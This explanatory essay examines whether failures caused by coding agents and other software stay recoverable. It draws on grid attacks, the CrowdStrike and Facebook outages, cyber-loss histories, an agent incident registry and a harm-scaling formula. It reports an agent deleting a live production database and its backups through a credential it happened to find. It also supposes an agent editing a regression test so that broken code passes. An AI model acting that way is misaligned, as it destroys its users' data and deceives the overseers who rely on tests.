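If one fault then destroyed 100 transformers on the same day, the ten free spares would leave 90 sites without a replacement. Those sites would wait at least three years, and longer if manufacturers couldn't fit in 90 extra orders. If the fault had also reached other regions, they might need the same factories. Engineers could route power around some of the missing transformers.

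None of these cases involved damage on the scale of a destroyed transformer or turbine. The attacks ruined modems and controllers, and the Polish turbine stopped without any reported damage. To destroy a transformer or turbine, a software fault would normally also have to get past protective devices, which are similar to the separate safety systems in industrial plants.

### Would an accident do the same damage?

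An accident is usually less harmful than an attack on the same system because nobody is trying to make the damage worse. In Poland, the attackers studied the smaller heat plant's network for days, then stopped its most important equipment in the middle of winter. They changed passwords and network addresses to slow the repair. A coding mistake might stop one of the controllers, but it would be very unlikely to also lock out the operators and disable the network equipment.

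Differences between sites protect better against accidents than against attacks, because attackers can adapt to each site. The Polish farms used communications controllers from two manufacturers, and the attackers damaged each kind in a different way. A mistake in one manufacturer's software would have affected only the farms that used that software.

But every affected site used the same family of Moxa devices to connect older equipment to the network. All of these devices had their default passwords, so the attackers could disable them in the same way at each site. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) warns that standard configurations make attacks repeatable. Accidents can repeat for the same reason. If those devices had shared a fault that stopped them on a certain date, all 30 farms could have lost contact with the grid operator that day without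 an attack.

Accidents can also disable the systems needed for recovery. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server received the stuck alarm program because the system was designed to transfer every program unchanged. Maersk's 150 directory servers failed together because they were connected and ran the same system, and there is no sign that the attackers knew these servers held the company's only copies of its directory. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the backups along with the database because both were on the same volume.

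An accident can also reach more machines than an attack. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers but left their data intact. The attack in Poland did more severe damage, but at far fewer sites.

A firmware mistake could severely damage many devices at once. In the Polish attack, hackers loaded corrupted firmware that made some controllers restart endlessly. A manufacturer could accidentally do the same with a bad update, and the devices might then be unable to download a correction. Many devices can check a digital signature to confirm that firmware came from the manufacturer, but a faulty official update would pass that check. Coding agents already contribute to such software, including ESP-IDF, a device toolkit with commits marked as involving AI.

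A staged rollout would catch most updates that stop a device immediately, but probably not a latent defect like the one in Microsoft's gateways. Latent defects also make backups less useful. When the turbine stopped at the smaller Polish heat plant, staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake, since maintenance was under way. They reloaded the saved control programs, a sensible response to a recent mistake as well as to an attack. This worked because the attackers hadn't altered the backups. If an agent had introduced a fault a year earlier, every backup since then would contain it, so reloading one wouldn't remove the fault.

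## The argument that software failures stay recoverable

People can copy software and data far more easily than they can replace a ruined transformer. Those who expect software failures to stay recoverable build on this difference, and their argument comes down to five premises:

1. People can reinstall software, because a working copy costs almost nothing to make.
2. They can restore lost data from backups.
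3. Essential services can run in a reduced form until the repair is complete.
4. Changes reach different systems at different times, so a fault rarely stops all of them at once.
5. Operators learn from small failures before they face a large one.

If all five premises hold, a coding agent's mistake could cause a very expensive outage but not a catastrophe. They also support one another. For example, if a hospital's backup fails, staff who can work on paper have time to rebuild the records.

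This list combines the views of several people. Tom Johansmeyer, who works in reinsurance and studies cyber losses at the University of Kent, relies mostly on how quickly people can undo damage to software and data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on gradual adoption and on preparing for failures.

### Gradual adoption and preparation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to prove itself in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They say a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail these earlier tests. Their point is about AI that misinterprets its goals, but it applies equally to careless coding agents.

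They also expect most of the harm from accidents to be local, which gives each country a reason to regulate its own use of AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, where local harm led to a backlash in many countries.

The cases in earlier sections fit these claims only partly. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete a live database because it found a credential that happened to allow the deletion, not because anyone had decided it was reliable enough. The claim that harm stays local fits a badly programmed factory better than a shared package or update. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, crashed computers around the world.

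Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that recovery is automatic. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does. Their proposals include early-warning systems, rules that require companies to report failures, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which is mostly about deliberate misuse. They point out that society dealt with early computer worms through safer operating systems, automated testing, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. But they concede that hospitals, power grids and schools are poorly defended and "will be at real risk", and they call governments' efforts on resilience underwhelming.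 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component today". On this view, failures can stay recoverable if people prepare for them, but people have not yet prepared enough.

Narayanan (2026) adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself.

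### What past cyber catastrophes cost

*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) makes a stronger claim, based on past losses, that the cost of a disaster depends less on how far it spreads than on how easily people can undo the damage. The WannaCry attack infected computers in about 150 countries and cost about $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about $100 billion.

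Power cuts show the same contrast. In 2015, a cyberattack cut off power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because it destroyed more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Most of the transformers were probably small ones that utilities keep in stock, since repairs would otherwise have taken much longer.

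*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The average loss was $14.8 billion. Total losses per period, summed from the individual estimates, fell steeply.

| Period | Events | Total loss (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion |
| 2007–2008 | 3 | $39 billion |
| 2013–2024 | 7 | $24 billion |

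Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes four events within 16 months as a sign that cyber catastrophes may be becoming more frequent, but together they cost only $5.7 billion. The worst year for cyber catastrophes was 2003, with losses of more than $130 billion. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb losses from cyber catastrophes, and that countries should focus more on recovering quickly and less on trying to prevent every attack.

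Johansmeyer admits that the estimates are rough. Many come from popular articles that list the worst computer viruses, and several of the largest rely on Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of exaggerating cyber risks. Johansmeyer replies that if the figures are too high, true losses were even smaller compared with natural disasters. This is a good defence of the claim that losses have been manageable, but not of the claim that they have fallen, because inflated estimates for the early years would make the fall look steeper than it was.

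Some recent figures may also be too low. The list puts the CrowdStrike failure at $1.7 billion, although Delta Air Lines alone estimated its losses at nearly a third of that. Another firm put the failure at $5.4 billion, but Johansmeyer rejected that estimate because it conflicted with insurers' figures.

A bigger limitation for this question is that 23 of the 24 events were attacks or malicious programs, and CrowdStrike's was the only accident. The list leaves out the 2003 blackout, which a software fault helped cause, and it measures harm in money rather than deaths. It is good evidence that companies can clean up after viruses and ransomware, but much weaker evidence about a mistake in the software that runs a power grid.

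### Why critics expect some harm to be permanent

Nagaraj and Lee, whose model of a shared shock appeared earlier, disagree most directly. They calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and blast radius. They prove that detecting or trying to reverse an action that nobody can undo can't make up for a failure to prevent it, so monitoring agents while they work leaves the risk of an irreversible disaster unchanged.

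The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which is already most of what it concludes. Engineers can often make such actions reversible. Railway, for example, now lets users undo the kind of deletion that PocketOS suffered. The result still matters where no undo is possible, such as when a controller opens the wrong valve, because it shows that protection has to be in place before the agent acts.

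In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues are more concerned with who can respond to a failure. They warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". If several companies' agents share a marketplace, for example, each company can stop its own agents but not the others'. On the open internet, there may be no authority that can stop them all.

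The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, finds that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. The argument for recoverability depends on someone stopping a failure while it is still small. Fewer chances to intervene and interactions between agents both make that less likely, though neither implies that the damage will be permanent.

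### Backups that contain the error

Restoring a backup works well when data disappears, because people notice the loss and know roughly when it happened. Silent corruption is harder to repair because the data becomes wrong without any error message, and automatic backups copy the wrong values.

Suppose a hospital group imports patients' weights from a clinic that records them in pounds. An agent rewrites the import program and accidentally leaves out the conversion to kilograms. A child who weighs 20 kilograms now appears in the records as weighing 44, and the software recommends more than twice the right dose of any drug dosed by weight. Staff discover the mistake after 90 days, but the group keeps backups for only 30, so every backup contains the error.

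Restoring an older archive wouldn't solve the problem, because it would erase 90 days of genuine records. The staff need to find and correct the imported weights, which is easy if each record shows which clinic it came from. Otherwise, nobody can tell from the number alone whether "44" is the weight of a small child or a teenager. Correcting the record also doesn't help a child who has already had the wrong dose.

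Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm believable but wrong data can do. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 post office operators in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system whose faults could make money appear to be missing. Parliament overturned many of the convictions in 2024, but some people had already gone to prison or lost their businesses. Horizon predates coding agents by years, and the harm came as much from officials' trust in the system as from its faults.

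Risk analysts have taken hidden faults in widely used software seriously since at least 2014. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe*, published that year, is a stress test for the economy triggered by a logic bomb, or hidden code that does damage under certain conditions, at a technology company that many other companies rely on.

A sceptic would reply that important data usually exists in more than one place. PocketOS's customers rebuilt their bookings from other records, and a bank can compare its records with those of other banks. Many databases also keep a log of every change, so engineers can undo one program's changes without losing the rest. This argument is convincing for payments, which at least two parties record, but weaker for a sensor reading or a patient's weight that only one system stored.

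### Faults that come back

Reinstalling an earlier version removes a fault only if that version doesn't have it and nobody puts it back. Agents could put it back in at least two ways. They may copy the fault from another part of the project, as the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments did, or they may change repaired code to work with other code that still has the fault, as could happen in Russo's billing example.

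The usual defence against a returning fault is a regression test, which reproduces the original failure and runs automatically on every later change. If an agent removes the bounds check again, the test fails. The fault is also easier to diagnose the second time, so it will more often cause another short outage than a catastrophe.

This defence has two gaps. A regression test for one function may not cover five copies of it elsewhere, so a team also has to search for similar code after every serious fault. Agents are probably good at this search if someone asks them to do it. An agent with permission to edit tests could also change the test to match the broken code. A team can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change to a regression test.

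### Losing the means of repair

A repair takes much longer if the fault also disables the tools engineers need to fix it. On 4 October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. It also cut off many of the internal tools and remote connections that engineers normally used to fix such problems, so some engineers had to go to the data centres in person. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

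Coding agents could create a similar dependency. A team that relies on an agent for repairs needs the agent's servers, a network connection and the software the agent runs on, such as Bun for Claude Code. If a cloud outage stopped a popular agent, thousands of teams could lose their main repair tool just when their own services failed.

Facebook's engineers fixed the problem within hours, as a sceptic would expect. Teams can also keep an older copy of their tools, use an agent from another company or repair the code by hand.

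Repairing code by hand takes people who understand it. When programmers write a system themselves, they learn how its parts fit together and which shortcuts are dangerous. If agents write and review most of the code, programmers may never learn this, and if experienced staff leave, their knowledge goes with them. Plant operators could lose their manual skills in the same way.

Agents can partly make up for lost knowledge, since they can read an unfamiliar program much faster than a new employee. That helps only while the agents are working and can correctly diagnose the fault. If the model they run on misinterpreted the program when it wrote the code, it may misinterpret it again during the repair.

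Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of how organisations use AI, which should preserve some of these skills. But an engineer who approves changes all day isn't necessarily learning how to restore a failed system. Practice is a better safeguard. A utility could have its staff run one pumping station by hand for a day each year, and a software team could restore a service from backups without using an agent. Both would find out how long the work takes before they had to do it in an emergency.

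### Harm before the repair is finished

The most serious objection is that a failure can cause irreversible harm even if the software is repaired. Spain's 2025 blackout was short, but restoring a backup or reinstalling software could not reverse the deaths that followed it.

The sceptic replies that software has rarely caused blackouts of this size. Johansmeyer (2025) compares past blackouts and finds that those caused by cyberattacks have been less severe and easier to remedy than people feared. The sceptic also argues that essential services prepare for power cuts whatever the cause, for example by keeping generators at hospitals.

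These are good reasons to think that most software failures won't kill many people. But a repairable failure can still do harm if the fallback runs out before engineers finish the repair.

### Do operators learn from small failures first?

Learning from small failures works best when a fault causes small failures before a serious one. An agent that deletes test databases gives its users a warning before it deletes a live one, but a latent defect like the one in Microsoft's gateways may give almost no warning. Even when someone notices a problem early, as a PHP developer did before PHP2Shell, it may not get fixed.

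Companies also have to tell one another what went wrong. The industry has no standard way to report agents' security failures and learn from them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Axios reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, have proposed a framework that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and preserve detailed records.

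For now, anyone studying these failures has to rely on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort to organise them, a registry of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible.

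| How the event became known | Records | Caused real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability that someone disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The failures with no attacker are the most relevant to this question. In 82 of them, the AI system itself took the harmful action. Of these, 44 involved physical machines that didn't use generative AI. The other 38 were failures by agents built on generative AI, and 34 of them caused real harm. In one, the Replit agent deleted a live database.

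The registry doesn't show how many failures were irreversible. Its design includes a field for this, but so few public reports include the information that Kumar and colleagues left the field out of their analysis.

Cascades are only slightly easier to study. One of the registry's tags marks failures that spread to other agents, sessions or workflows, but it doesn't measure how far they spread. A record can carry several tags, and automatic rules assigned all the tags on 175 of the 451 tagged records. Kumar and colleagues warn against using tag counts to estimate how common a type of failure is.

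### Why the registry can't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks, and nobody knows either number. If, for illustration, the 34 harmful failures all happened during the 136.1 million units of coding work recorded in the Coding Agents Index by late August, the rate would be about one failure in four million units. If only one harmful failure in a thousand became public, the true rate would be about one in four thousand. Nobody can tell from the registry which rate is closer to the truth.

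The measured rate of harm also depends on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action, 24% describe events that caused real harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of those 336 records. Excluding those 75 raises the share to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, although the agents haven't changed. The project's page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that its counts reflect who publishes and don't provide base rates.

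Counting irreversible failures would have the same problem. People probably report a permanently deleted database more often than one they restored in ten minutes, so the registry would exaggerate the share of failures that are permanent. But companies have reasons to hide their worst failures, which would lower the reported share. Compulsory reporting would improve the count of failures, but researchers would still need to know how many tasks agents had completed.

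Finally, each event gets one record in the registry, however many people it affected. A failure that stopped a thousand hospitals would count the same as one that stopped a single website, so we could learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from even a perfect count of events. Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry to find kinds of failure that safety tests have missed. It is well suited to that because an attacker triggers every one of the 1,054 cases in the test suite they examined.

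### How harm grows with the number of failed systems

Johansmeyer argues that the economic harm from a cyberattack is "largely a function of time". A simple estimate of an outage's cost therefore has three factors:

total harm = systems affected × harm per hour × hours to recover

If the other factors stay the same, doubling any one of them doubles the total. In practice, recovery often also takes longer when more systems are affected, because the same people have to repair them all.

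Suppose a fault stops 1,000 systems, and each outage costs the operator $1,000 an hour. Engineers need 4 hours to find a repair, and crews can then fix 50 systems an hour. The first systems return after about 4 hours and the last after 24, so the average outage is 14 hours. The total loss is 1,000 × $1,000 × 14, or $14 million.

With N systems, h dollars of harm per hour, D hours to find the repair and c repairs an hour, the last system waits N/c hours after the repair is found and the average system waits half as long. The total is

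N × h × (D + N/2c)

N appears twice because an extra failed system adds its own losses and lengthens the queue for the others. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example. In the last column, each system has a fallback, such as paper records, that works for 24 hours. After that, the harm per hour is ten times as high.

| Change | Average hours to recover | Total harm | Total if the fallback lasts 24 hours |
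|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | $14 million | $14 million |
| Finding the repair takes twice as long | 18 | $18 million | $22 million |
| Crews work half as fast | 24 | $24 million | $69 million |
| Harm per hour doubles | 14 | $28 million | $28 million |
| Twice as many systems fail | 24 | $48 million | $138 million |
| Ten times as many systems fail | 104 | $1.04 billion | $8.33 billion |
| Ten times as many fail, but one remote update fixes them all | 4 | $40 million | $40 million |

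Doubling the number of failed systems raises the total damage more than doubling any other factor. The damage more than triples, and grows almost tenfold if the fallback runs out after a day. Correlated failures therefore worry people even if each one is easy to repair, because systems that fail together have to wait their turn for repair. A thousand separate failures spread over a year would never form a queue.

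In the last row, the ability to repair systems remotely cuts the cost of a failure from billions of dollars to $40 million. If a coding agent makes a mistake, whether machines can still download a fix may therefore matter more than how quickly someone writes it.

The example assumes that every system shares the same repair crews. If each organisation has its own technicians, repair capacity grows with the number of failures, and doubling the number of failed systems only doubles the harm. This was partly true of the CrowdStrike repair, since hospitals and airlines had their own staff to work on crashed computers. Repairs to specialised equipment are more likely to depend on a few manufacturers or contractors. The formula also measures all harm in dollars, so it can't show when harm becomes irreversible.

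### Why past losses may be a poor guide

Johansmeyer's history covers 27 years without a cyber event that changed society. That record is evidence against frequent disasters, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. If such an event had a 1% chance each year, there would still be a 76% chance of seeing none in 27 years (0.99^27). This calculation assumes the risk stayed constant.

Agents could change the risk without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 100 electricity suppliers each have a 1% chance a year of a software failure that lasts a week. If the failures are independent, about one supplier would fail each year, and the others could lend it engineers and equipment. After 27 years and around 27 failures, the record would look like strong evidence that such failures are manageable.

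Suppose the suppliers all adopt the same agent, and their failures become perfectly correlated. Each supplier still fails once a century on average, but all 100 fail in the same week. The chance of no failures in the next 27 years is again 76%. The record would look better than before, but the rare week with failures would be far worse, because no supplier could get help from another that was still working. Real agents' failures won't be perfectly correlated, but any increase in correlation shifts the risk towards longer periods without failures and worse weeks when they happen.

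Predictions of extreme losses have the opposite weakness, because they rely on scenarios that haven't happened. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a hypothetical attack on the financial system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds this hard to believe, because it is more than ten times the cost of all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* takes scenarios more seriously and uses a framework to estimate losses from extreme events, including IT failures that hit several sectors. Future losses could exceed the past maximum, as the suppliers' example shows, but a frightening scenario isn't evidence that such losses are likely.

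Sceptics have a better reply, that the world has already recovered from something like this. In the early 2000s, most personal computers ran Windows, and worms could use the same weakness in millions of them. Johansmeyer's two most expensive events, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, both spread through Windows computers and cost about $73 billion each in today's money, but people cleaned up the computers and carried on.

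The costliest events in this episode came when a shared weakness was easiest to exploit, as the critics would predict. All of the damage proved recoverable, which also fits the sceptics' view. But hospitals in 2003 relied much less on connected computers than they do now, and their staff had worked on paper more recently. The people who repaired the damage could also write code without the systems that the worms attacked.

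Both sides favor relying on more than one model. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a weakness in a widely used model affects every application that uses it, and they cite the Windows worms as an example. Using more models would help only partly, because different models make many of the same mistakes.
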